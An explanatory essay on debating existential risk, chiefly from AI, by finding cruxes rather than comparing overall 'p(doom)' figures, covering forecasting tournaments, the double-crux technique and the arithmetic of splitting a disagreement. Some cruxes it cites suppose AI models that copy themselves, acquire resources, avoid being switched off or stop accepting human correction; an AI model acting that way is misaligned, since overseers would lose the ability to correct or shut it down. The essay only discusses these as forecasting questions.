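# Debating Low-Probability Existential Risks Through Cruxes Rather Than Overall Probabilities

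## Why debates about the overall probability stall

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). People who study such events often summarize their view as a single probability that the catastrophe happens by some date. Informed people give probabilities that differ a hundredfold or more, and arguing about the numbers seldom narrows the gap. They can instead look for the narrower claims that cause their disagreement, known as cruxes, agree on what would settle them, and argue about those.

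*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports two forecasts from 2023 of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A group of sceptics put it at 0.1% and a more worried group put it at 25%. The second figure is 250 times the first, but nobody could tell from the figures alone why the groups disagree. Someone at 0.1% may think that AI will never become capable enough to threaten everyone, that it will but engineers will keep control of it, or that the danger is real but lies after 2100. Someone at 25% may reject all of these beliefs or only one. If the two argue about which number is better, neither knows which of the other's beliefs to challenge.

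### What the figures mean

The two standard readings of probability are frequency and degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is given what that person knows. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against extinction probabilities, opens with an example of frequency. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could redo the calculation. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no such records for extinction, and every figure for it is a degree of belief. Someone at 25% thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing a heart from a shuffled pack of cards, while someone at 0.1% thinks it is about as likely as tossing ten heads in a row.

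Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't, so 25% is 1 to 3 and 0.1% is 1 to 999. They make it easy to update a belief, because evidence multiplies them. Suppose both people learn of something that is ten times as likely to occur in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The sceptic's odds become 10 to 999, or about 1%, and the worried person's become 10 to 3, or about 77%. The same evidence moves the sceptic by less than one percentage point and the worried person by more than fifty. Moving the sceptic to 25% would take evidence that multiplies the odds by 333.

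With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected eight million deaths and a 1% chance to eighty million. A government that weighs costs against benefits could therefore justify spending ten times as much on the larger risk, even though both probabilities sound like "no" in everyday life. Few people handle such numbers well. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, claimed to be a techno-optimist with an estimate of only 15% for AI existential risk. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if the estimate were about a thousand times lower.

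Most overall probabilities depend on conditional ones, meaning the chance of one thing if another is true. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) has a 2% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does. Another thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving and a 2% chance of then leading to catastrophe. If neither sees any other route to disaster, both arrive at an overall figure of 1%, even though they disagree widely about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, complains, among other things, that people who state the same number may have quite different pictures of how the world works.

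### One label for several events

People discussing AI call the overall probability "p(doom)". Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the events they mean by it. It can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200. It can also be a conditional probability, the chance that everyone dies soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas) or of superintelligence. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future.

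Each version has its own cruxes. The ten-year figure depends heavily on whether today's language models can lead to AGI at all. That question doesn't affect the figure that assumes superintelligence, where the main issue is how hard it would be to align such a system, that is, to make it pursue the goals its makers intend.

The word "doom" is just as loose. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can include a future where people survive but machines hold all the power. A reader's comment under King's post gives an example in which Alice puts the probability of doom at 90% and Bob puts it at 5%, though both think humans will very probably lose control to AI. Alice counts that loss of control as doom, while Bob counts only killing and considers the loss of control acceptable in exchange for the technology.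 They may already agree on whether AI would kill everyone, yet they can argue about it for an hour and never discuss whether the technology is worth losing control.

Even among careful forecasters, the size of the gap depends on the event. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, covers the results of the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Domain experts gave human extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6% chance, and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) gave it 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%, so the experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' rather than six times.

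Unstated assumptions about what people will do cause similar trouble. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a talk at Harvard the same question, but told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%. People who attend a talk on extinction are not a representative sample, so the added assumption may explain little of the difference. Still, anyone who expects governments to intervene has to answer the two questions differently, and a listener who hears only "5%" or "50%" can't tell which question the speaker was answering. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky wants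 probabilities to be conditional on what people do.

### No record to check

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on these figures, because a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. Insurers can point to past accidents among similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no such reference class, and the substitutes people propose (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, deadly accidents) are not evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can use a physical model to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare enormous ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Forecasters are left with their own judgements, which vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the most worried quarter of AI experts put the probability of extinction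 by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, at least a hundred times the highest estimate among the least worried quarter of superforecasters.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI research, puts the risk from AI at 10% to 20% but says anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The same article gives the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%.

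We can use forecasters' records on other questions to decide whom to trust only if their skill carries over and scores can detect skill at very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor examine the second condition by comparing two hypothetical forecasters. F always knows and states the true probability of an event. G knows it too but never goes below 1%, and so overstates one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G errs on only one event in a hundred, and each error worsens G's score only slightly, so luck on the other events outweighs the difference. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade forecasts, F and G would each have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G. Under the Brier score, which grades by squared error, they would each need about a trillion.

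Those numbers depend a good deal on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, their luck would cancel out wherever they agreed, and the logarithmic rule would need closer to a hundred thousand questions, which is still far more than any person will answer.

### A verdict that comes too late

The sceptic gave a 99.9% chance of reaching the end of 2100 without a catastrophe, and the worried forecaster gave 75%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the outcome will favour the sceptic by only about 4 to 3, after a wait of three-quarters of a century. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

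Researchers have tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it helps with existential risks. Where evidence is scarce, a forecaster can score well by staying close to the medians published by an earlier tournament, and estimates would then converge without anyone learning anything. Narayanan and Kapoor don't have this objection to forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those within a few years.

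### Agreement inside the gap

The two groups at 0.1% and 25% agreed on more than those figures suggest. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' median was 90% and the worried group's was 88%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being short of extinction, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%. Karger cautions that the two sides may have pictured different things when they agreed about powerful AI. Even so, much of the 250-fold gap seems to concern when things go wrong and how badly, so the two groups would have gained little by debating whether such AI is possible.

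A single probability also combines what a person has evidence for with what that person does not know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. A player has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and could reasonably estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But the player has seen a star on only one of the six faces, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls the one-in-six figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for a claim, and the four-in-six figure Plausibility, the share not ruled out by evidence against the claim.

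Lohn then shows that the 0.1% and 25% groups could have identical Belief in catastrophe. Suppose each group has evidence for catastrophe worth 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the sceptics have evidence against it worth 0.4995, the evidence for catastrophe is 0.1% of their total. If the worried group has evidence against it worth only 0.0015, the evidence for catastrophe is 25% of theirs. The rest of the scale, half of it for the sceptics and nearly all of it for the worried group, is ignorance. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much anybody knows. This is arithmetically possible, but the reasons the groups gave suggest that they also differed on the evidence for catastrophe. To find out where experts differ, Lohn would have policymakers also ask each one how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is.

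### The case for stating a figure anyway

Karger defends collecting overall probabilities from experts and superforecasters. People who testify at congressional hearings on AI, or draft policy on it, already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely disclose the estimate they start from. Karger argues that published probabilities make disagreement in such a complicated policy debate easier to discuss, because a participant can say "I am much less concerned than these people" and explain why. Karger compares the figures to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison works better for tracking opinion than for judging accuracy, because inflation forecasters can regularly check their estimates against new data. Karger grants that both groups may be wrong, and that nobody yet knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely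 events.

People who refuse to give a number still make a judgement about the risk. Molly Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, which is a forecast without a number. A percentage means the same thing to both sides once they have agreed on the event, whereas readers interpret words like "unlikely" differently. *In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a more modest case for giving a number, which is that it quickly shows that two people disagree and invites them to ask why.

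Hickman gives an example of where that question can lead. One person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. They agree that an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day would worry them more. The attack would raise the first person's estimate to one in a thousand, but the second's only to 10.2%. The second person's estimate would change less because they already give such an attack an 80% chance and have largely allowed for it, while the first gives it a 1% chance.

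The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times that person's overall estimate of one in a million. The error can't be detected from the overall estimate alone, but anyone can spot it once the conditional estimates are written down. The two people can now argue about the narrower question of whether such an attack is coming.

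## What a crux is, and how two people look for a shared one

A crux is a claim that a person's belief depends on, so that changing their mind about the claim would change their mind about the belief. Suppose Anna thinks a lake is unsafe to swim in because it has crocodiles, and Ben thinks it is safe because it has none. Each would change their mind about swimming if convinced that the other was right about the crocodiles. The presence of crocodiles is a crux for both of them, and because they disagree about it, it is a double crux.

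The Center for Applied Rationality, an organization that teaches reasoning skills at workshops, developed a technique for finding such claims. *Double Crux*, a chapter by Duncan Sabien in the Center's handbook, describes two people who disagree about a statement U (for "ultimate question"). They look for another statement, C (for "crux"), about which they also disagree and which could change either one's mind about U. They have succeeded once they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about C. Anna and Ben both accept that the lake is safe if it has no crocodiles and unsafe if it has some. That makes C and U nearly equivalent for them, but C is much easier to check because a ranger can search the lake for crocodiles.

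People who argue to win have a reason to hide their cruxes. As Sabien points out, they may bury the one that matters in a list of eleven supporting points and let the opponent waste time on the other ten. Each person knows what their own beliefs depend on far better than an opponent can guess, so two people who both want the right answer can save a lot of effort by telling each other their cruxes.

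People can also use the definition to catch their own mistakes. If Ben thinks the lake is safe only if it has no crocodiles, he can't be more confident that it is safe than that it has no crocodiles. Suppose he is 90% sure that it is safe but only 60% sure that it has no crocodiles. That leaves a 40% chance of crocodiles, so the chance that the lake is unsafe must be at least 40%, not 10%. Either one of his numbers is wrong or crocodiles aren't his crux.

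### The conversation, step by step

Anna and Ben first make the disagreement concrete. "Safe" could mean safe from crocodiles, currents or sewage, for a child or an adult, today or all summer. They settle on whether an adult who swims for half an hour this afternoon will come out unhurt. Sabien recommends specific test cases like this, and illustrates the danger of vague words with a story about Sherman Kent of the CIA. In the 1950s Kent found that analysts who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report meant probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

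Next, each of them writes down what would change their mind. Anna lists only proof that there are no crocodiles. Ben lists crocodiles, a strong current and sewage. When they compare lists, they find crocodiles on both. Ben would also stay out if the current were strong, but neither of them thinks it is, so they don't debate it.

They then reword the shared item so that both would recognize the answer. They change "There are crocodiles in the lake" to "at least one crocodile more than a metre long is living in the lake this week". Each imagines learning that this is true, then that it is false, and checks for remaining doubts. Sabien calls this step "resonate". Ben imagines a ranger finding a two-metre crocodile and agrees that he would stay out. Anna imagines the ranger finding nothing and realizes she would still be nervous unless the search took place at night, when a crocodile's eyes shine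 in torchlight. They add a night search to the wording.

If the ranger is away, they can repeat the process on the question of whether there are crocodiles. Anna believes there are because a neighbour reported seeing one in March. Ben doesn't, because he thinks the winters are too cold for a crocodile to survive. Both accept that the neighbour probably saw a log if the winters are too cold, and probably saw a crocodile otherwise. The new double crux is whether a crocodile could survive January in this lake, and they can settle it with a reference book and the temperature records. Sabien expects many conversations to need several rounds before they reach a checkable fact.

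Eli Tyre, who says he has probably spent more time on the technique than anyone, writes in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that he doesn't endorse following Sabien's steps in order. In his experience, people seldom find double cruxes by comparing lists. They usually find them when one person makes a point and the other stops to ask whether it would change their own mind. Tyre attributes about 60% of the technique's power to being specific, and estimates that around half of all disagreements disappear once people have said exactly what they mean. He also advises writing down the chain of cruxes and having a third person steer the conversation, since the two who disagree are busy with the subject.

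How useful a shared crux is depends on what the two people know. A reader of Sabien's chapter complains that people who practise the technique tend to search their own heads for a crux, and compares them to people arguing about whether a surgeon is cutting correctly when none of them has studied surgery. They would do better to open a textbook. Anna and Ben had the same problem with the winters, and the reference book helped them more than further conversation could have.

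### How much a crux has to matter

In the lake example, C decides the matter completely, but few beliefs about existential risk do. Someone whose estimate falls from 25% to 10% has changed their mind a great deal without going from "yes" to "no". *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, an informal request to readers of the online forum LessWrong, therefore uses a graded definition. A proposition C is a crux for someone if they give it a probability between 5% and 95%, and if P(U | C) and P(U | not C), their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI if C is true and if it is false, differ by at least 5%.

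A crux can also be a quantity, such as the year in which AI reaches human level, once people choose the values that separate "early" from "late". One person who replied to the request was a little under 90% confident that the most capable AI models would keep accepting correction from humans, and expected to raise their estimate of doom "by a lot" if that turned out to be false. This question easily meets the definition of a crux, even though the person thinks the bad answer is unlikely.

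The definition doesn't specify whether the 5% shift is in percentage points or relative to the estimate, which matters a great deal for small risks. If it is in percentage points, C can be a crux only if one of its two answers is at least 5% likely and catastrophe is at least 5% likely given that answer. Together these contribute at least 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, to the overall probability, so anyone whose overall estimate is below 0.25% has no cruxes, including the sceptics who put the risk from AI at 0.1%. If the shift is relative, a move from 0.1% to 0.105% is enough, and almost any relevant fact becomes a crux. Neither reading helps much in a debate between someone at 0.1% and someone at 25%. Researchers have since proposed continuous measures, which score a claim by how much learning the answer is expected to reduce one person's uncertainty (its value of information) or the gap between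 two people (its value of discrimination).

### Claims that are easy to mistake for a crux

A person's strongest argument may not be a crux. Suppose Ben asks Anna why she won't swim, and she answers that the lake has no lifeguard. Ben can't refute this good argument. The town then hires a lifeguard, but Anna still stays on the shore. Pablo, in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, relates cruxes to the idea of a "true rejection", a person's real reason for rejecting a view. Critics often raise objections that aren't their true rejections, because they would still reject the view even if someone fully answered the objection. This probably happens a lot in public debates, where speakers choose arguments that will impress an audience. A person can test whether an argument is a crux by imagining it refuted and checking whether their conclusion would change.

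A premise that both people accept can be essential to the conclusion and still be useless to debate. Anna and Ben would both happily swim among crocodiles if they became convinced that crocodiles were harmless. But both are certain that crocodiles attack people, so that premise can't explain why one of them is in the water and the other isn't. Similarly, the sceptical and worried forecasters whose estimates of AI catastrophe differed 250-fold both expected powerful AI by 2100, so they had little to gain from debating whether it would arrive by then.

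A red flag is an event that would greatly change someone's estimate if it happened, however unlikely it is. If a lorry overturned and spilled pesticide into the lake, Ben would get out at once, but he puts the chance of that this afternoon at one in a million. He should keep an eye on the road but not spend the afternoon discussing lorries, because he will almost certainly learn only that there was no spill, as he expected. For this reason, the graded definition excludes red flags by setting a minimum chance of 5%.

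The same event can be a red flag for one person and a minor matter for another. In Molly Hickman's example of an attack on the US power grid, the less worried person gave the attack a 1% chance. Once that person's inconsistent numbers are corrected, the attack could still raise their estimate of existential risk by as much as a hundredfold, which makes it a red flag for them. The more worried person, whose estimate was 10%, gave the attack an 80% chance and would have moved to 10.2% if it happened. To be consistent, they would have to move to 9.2% if it didn't, a difference of one percentage point between the two outcomes. The attack doesn't meet the 5% definition for either person, because the first considers it too unlikely and the second's estimate would move too little. It is still clearly useful for them to discuss, since they disagree so much about whether it will happen. A fixed threshold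 therefore works better for drawing up a personal list of cruxes than for choosing what two people should debate.

Differences of values are harder to spot. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that a swimmer has a one in 10,000 chance of meeting a crocodile, but Ben thinks a swim is worth the risk and Anna doesn't. If they argue about whether the lake is "safe", they may think they disagree about the lake, but searching it won't resolve their disagreement. Different values can also lead two people to give different probabilities for a vaguely defined event such as "doom", because each can apply the word to the outcomes they dislike. If the event is precisely defined, different values alone are no reason for their estimates to differ, but they still matter when the two discuss what anyone should do about the risk.

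Tyre accepts that fundamental values exist but thinks disagreements rarely come down to them, and suspects that people who believe they have reached one have missed a more productive line of conversation. For example, Ben might change his mind about what a swim is worth after talking to someone who had survived an attack. How often fundamental values end a conversation seems to depend on the people and the topic. Raemon, a LessWrong writer who looked into why the technique hadn't spread further, reports in *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* that people who practised it at local meetups sometimes quickly reached clashing moral intuitions, such as whether preventing suffering matters more than freedom, and made little progress.

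### Beliefs that rest on many considerations

A commenter on Raemon's post raises the most common objection to the technique. People often hold a belief for many reasons, and even a perfectly rational person might not give it up after losing any one of them. Suppose someone has 20 independent reasons to expect that AI will not cause a catastrophe, and each multiplies the odds for that view by 1.3. Starting from even odds, the 20 reasons together give odds of about 190 to 1, or 99.5%. If an opponent refutes one of them, the odds fall to 146 to 1, or 99.3%, and refuting a second also has little effect. The commenter adds that two people's cruxes have no particular reason to overlap, but also found that the technique worked reasonably well in practice.

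Tyre has often heard the objection and reports finding double cruxes even among people who expected their beliefs to have this structure. He also offers a theoretical reply. Suppose Alice and Bob each weigh 50 considerations, and Alice finds that most point one way while Bob finds that most point the other. If the considerations were independent, this would be a remarkable coincidence. More probably they are correlated, and the crux is a deeper "generating belief" that leads Alice to read most of them one way and Bob the other.

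Rough arithmetic supports him. If each of 50 independent considerations were as likely to push Alice's estimate above Bob's as below it, most would cancel out, leaving a surplus of about seven on one side. The gap between 0.1% and 25% is a factor of 333 in odds. For a surplus of seven to produce it, each consideration would have to more than double the odds, which would make it large enough to be worth debating on its own. So when two people are that far apart, either some of their considerations are large or the small ones have a common source.

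The argument is weaker for people chosen because they disagree, since the most and least worried members of a large crowd will include some whose many small reasons all happen to favor one side. A belief that generates many others may also be very broad. If Alice's 50 readings all come from a feeling that people usually learn to manage new technologies, she and Bob have found the source of their disagreement but still have nothing they can check.

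A less ambitious way to deal with many considerations is to allow for claims that count as cruxes only in combination, as both Tyre and *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* do. The writer of one reply to that request expected AI to need only a few more incremental insights, and thought the computing hardware of 2040 could make up for some missing ones. If both beliefs proved false, the writer's median date for strong AI could move by more than ten years. Someone who asked about only one of the beliefs would have missed this combined effect.

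Tyre sometimes stops looking for a single crux, lists all the key considerations on paper and works through them one at a time. This needs a firm facilitator, because people jump between topics unless they can see that someone has written their other concerns down. When two people's cruxes don't overlap, they can still investigate each other's. If Anna's crux is crocodiles and Ben's is currents, one trip round the lake with a ranger might change either person's mind.

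### When people disagree about what counts as evidence

The search can also end at a disagreement about how to judge what is true. Raemon counts this among the technique's failures, since resolving such a disagreement often doesn't seem worth the effort, and suggests that it may explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson never settled their long argument about AI. A commenter on the post had twice tried the technique on a concrete practical question and both times ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare. They couldn't make the technique work even though both parties were utilitarians, who think the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall.

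Another commenter replied that this is a success, because the two people have found out what they really disagree about and can stop arguing about things that won't change their minds. That is a fair point, but if they had to make a practical decision, they still have to make it.

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that some disagreements have no rational solution. In his view, people can argue productively only if they share background commitments, including a common idea of what would settle the question. In a deep disagreement those commitments clash, so it "cannot be resolved through the use of argument". *Deep Disagreement Reexamined*, which introduced a reprint of the essay twenty years later, calls this claim "radical and shocking". Fogelin was writing for people who taught critical thinking, and he seemed to be telling them that it was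 no use on some important issues.

Richard Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, answered that people can resolve a disagreement rationally without either of them winning. If neither can show that their own starting point is better, the reasonable course may be for both to suspend judgement, which ends the disagreement. Feldman thinks this may be the right response to the cases Fogelin describes. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, finds this notion of resolution rather superficial. Feldman takes Fogelin's worry to be about deeply held principles that arguments cannot change. On Henderson's other reading, the worry is that the two people have too little in common to argue from, and suspending judgement doesn't change that.

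Suspending judgement is also awkward when the disagreement is about a probability. Two people who disagree about whether God exists can both say they don't know. Two people who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and 25% could say the same, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI would still have to treat the risk as large or small. The most the two people could do is each admit to a wide range, which would at least show how much of their disagreement comes from ignorance.

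Disputes about existential risk include clashes of this kind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want a forecast to rest on a record of similar events or a tested model before governments act on it. Others think that careful reasoning about a technology nobody has built yet can justify a substantial probability. Neither side is likely to change the other's standard quickly. They may still be able to share a crux, because people who disagree about how much weight an argument deserves can agree about how to interpret an observation. If both would change their estimates on seeing some particular event in the next few years, they can make that event the crux without settling what counts as good evidence. Fogelin's pessimism then applies only where no such event exists, or where the two would interpret it in opposite ways.

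### Evidence that the technique works

There appears to be no controlled test of double crux. Sabien describes the technique as preliminary and says that it "has yet to receive formal study". The Center for Applied Rationality did survey participants at its workshops, where people paired off, found something they disagreed about and discussed it for about 20 minutes with staff available to help. Of the 124 people who filled in a form afterwards, 49% said they had found a double crux. Respondents rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 out of 10 on average, with an average of 8.1 among those who had found a double crux and 7.6 among those who had not.

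About half of the willing, supervised participants thought they had found a shared crux in 20 minutes, which is encouraging for a first attempt. But those who didn't find one enjoyed the conversation almost as much, which suggests that most of the value they saw in it came from talking carefully with someone who disagreed. The form also had no question about whether anyone had changed their mind or whether their beliefs had become more accurate, and people who have paid to attend a workshop tend to think well of it.

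In an informal comparison, the Center's instructors taught double crux to half of a workshop and general principles of good disagreement to the other half. They judged that the double crux group did noticeably better when both groups later tried to resolve real disagreements. However, only the double crux group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions. If Tyre is right that most of the benefit comes from being specific, the result may have nothing to do with cruxes. A proper test would teach both groups to be specific, assign pairs at random, and measure whether they agreed more and whether they were right. Later studies of cruxes in forecasting, including adversarial collaborations (joint projects in which opponents agree in advance what evidence would move each of them), measured changes in probabilities, but they tested procedures other than double crux.

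Public examples are scarce too. The best known is a conversation Sarah Constantin had with a man named John before an audience in 2017, about the community of people who try to improve human reasoning. In *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (2017), Constantin reports that they traced their disagreement to whether the community's projects for better thinking were making progress. John thought they were, but Constantin had not seen convincing evidence. They agreed that this was their double crux and left it unresolved.

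Two spectators later described the event in comments under Raemon's post. One had learned more about the technique from watching it than from any written account, and thought the audience had probably made the conversation easier to follow. The other noticed that neither speaker represented the spectators' views, so Constantin and John could have changed each other's minds completely without touching on anything this listener thought relevant.

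## Measuring how much of a disagreement a crux explains

Two people who have found a candidate crux can work out how much of their disagreement comes from it. They need a few probabilities from each person and some arithmetic. A person's overall probability is an average of two conditional ones, the chance of U if C is true and the chance of U if C is false, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(¬C) × P(U | ¬C)

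The symbol ¬C means that C is false. Suppose someone gives C a 30% chance, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% if C is true and 10% if it is false. Their overall probability of catastrophe has to be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10%, or 13%.

Any three of these numbers normally determine the fourth. The Forecasting Research Institute relied on this in its 2023 project on AI risk, which produced the forecasts of 0.1% and 25%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the project's full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the researchers asked participants for P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), then calculated P(U | ¬C). A negative result means the answers contradict each other, as the less worried person's did in Molly Hickman's power-grid example. The researchers asked people to revise such answers and discarded only six of 647 sets for remaining inconsistent.

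When C is likely, the calculated number is very sensitive to small changes in the estimate given C. Suppose someone's overall probability of catastrophe is 20% and they give C an 80% chance. If they put catastrophe at 21% given C, the formula implies 16% without C. If they say 22% instead, it implies 12%. Few people can tell 21% from 22% by introspection, so it would be safer to ask for all four numbers and discuss any mismatch.

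P(U | C) is the probability a person would assign to U after learning that C is true, which may not reflect the effect they think C would have on U. Suppose C is that the US government passes a set of AI regulations. Someone may think the regulations would reduce the risk, yet raise their estimate of it on hearing they had passed, because a government that passes them has probably seen something alarming. Most participants in the project seem to have answered this way, so we can't tell from their answers which policies they thought would help.

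### Splitting the gap

Write p for a person's P(C), u for P(U | C) and v for P(U | ¬C), so that P(U) = pu + (1 − p)v. A Δ before a letter means the difference between the two people, and a bar over it means their average. The difference between two products splits exactly into two parts, Δ(pu) = ūΔp + p̄Δu. Treating (1 − p)v in the same way gives the whole gap between the two overall probabilities:

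gap = Δp(ū − v̄) + p̄Δu + (1 − p̄)Δv

The Δp term comes from disagreement about whether C will happen. The Δu and Δv terms come from disagreement that would remain once both people knew whether C happened.

The gap between two people's probabilities can divide in very different ways, as two pairs from the report show. Rosenberg and colleagues invented Alice and Bob to illustrate a nearly perfect crux. For this pair, C is that AI causes "transformative" economic growth by 2030. Blake and Yael are aliases for two real participants, a sceptic and a member of the worried group. Their C is that, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals (a testing organization now called METR) or a similar project concludes that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

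| | P(U) | P(C) | P(U \| C) | P(U \| ¬C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1% | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Bob | 40% | 44% | 90% | 0.7% |
| Blake | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Alice's and Bob's risk estimates are 39 percentage points apart. Their values for P(C) differ by 43 points, and on average they think C would raise the risk by 89.6 points, so disagreement about C accounts for 0.43 × 89.6, or 38.5 points. The remaining half a point comes from their different estimates of the risk if the growth never happens. If Alice adopted Bob's 44% for P(C) and changed nothing else, her risk estimate would rise from 1% to 39.7%. If Bob adopted Alice's 1%, his would fall from 40% to 1.6%. Since C explains nearly all of their disagreement, they should spend their whole debate on economic growth.

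Blake's and Yael's estimates are 22.7 points apart, but their disagreement about C, whether the testers will find the dangerous abilities, accounts for only 0.9 of those points. If Yael adopted Blake's 15% probability for C, Yael's overall estimate would fall from 22.9% to 21.1%. If Blake adopted Yael's 31.5%, Blake's overall estimate would rise by less than a hundredth of a point. The 0.9 is the average of these two changes. Of the remaining gap, 7.0 points come from how much they would still disagree if the testers found the abilities, and 14.7 from how much they would still disagree if the testers didn't. A debate about C could therefore end in complete agreement and leave their overall estimates almost as far apart as before.

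The other 21.8 points are partly disagreement about what the test result would mean. But the Δu and Δv parts contain everything that C leaves unexplained, including reasons that have nothing to do with C. For example, if C is that a coin lands heads, Blake and Yael agree about its chance and agree that it has no bearing on the risk, but the formula still assigns their entire gap to Δu and Δv.

We can separate the two by working out how strong each person thinks the evidence is. On Yael's numbers, a positive finding has a 42% chance in a world heading for an AI catastrophe and a 28% chance in one that isn't, so it is about 1.5 times as likely in the first. On Blake's, the chances are 16.5% and 15%, so it is 1.1 times as likely. They read the finding differently, but neither thinks it is strong evidence, and most of their gap was there before they considered it.

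Their comments fit the numbers. Blake thought the question was largely about whether testers could pressure a model into behavior they would count as dangerous. Blake would have given a "far, far lower" probability if it had been about models doing these things unprompted in the real world. Yael guessed that a positive finding would be "a moderately doomy signal" and admitted to being confused. Blake and Yael may get further by looking for a stricter test than by arguing about this one.

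### How much one person expects to learn

To calculate a question's value of information (VOI) for one person, we need a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, which for a probability x is

H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

Entropy is zero when x is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. The value of information is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [p H(u) + (1 − p) H(v)]

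Rosenberg and colleagues define the value of information (VOI) as the expected improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score, which equals the expected reduction in entropy. They use base-10 logarithms, but the base affects only the units. In their example, a forecaster puts existential catastrophe at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI will be replicating itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. The forecaster would move to 28% if that happened and to 15.7% if it didn't. The entropy of the initial forecast is 0.2173. It would rise to 0.2575 at 28%, which is closer to an even chance, and fall to 0.1887 at 15.7%. The weighted average of these two values is 0.2128, so the VOI is 0.0045.

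To interpret that number, we can compare it with the maximum possible. A question that revealed whether the catastrophe happens would remove all 0.2173 of the forecaster's uncertainty, and the example achieves 2.1% of that. Even questions that would change a forecast a lot can score low on this scale. Suppose someone who puts the catastrophe at 25% gives C a 20% chance, and would fall to about 6% if C happened and rise to about 30% if it didn't. C would achieve only about 5% of the maximum.

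A question can sound important but have no value of information (VOI) for a particular person. In one entry from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, a sceptic called Eve puts the risk at 3%. Eve sees a 15% chance that there will be both costly AI-enabled cyberattacks and a security breach that kills or injures at least a hundred people. Eve's estimate would still be 3% if both happened, so the VOI is zero.

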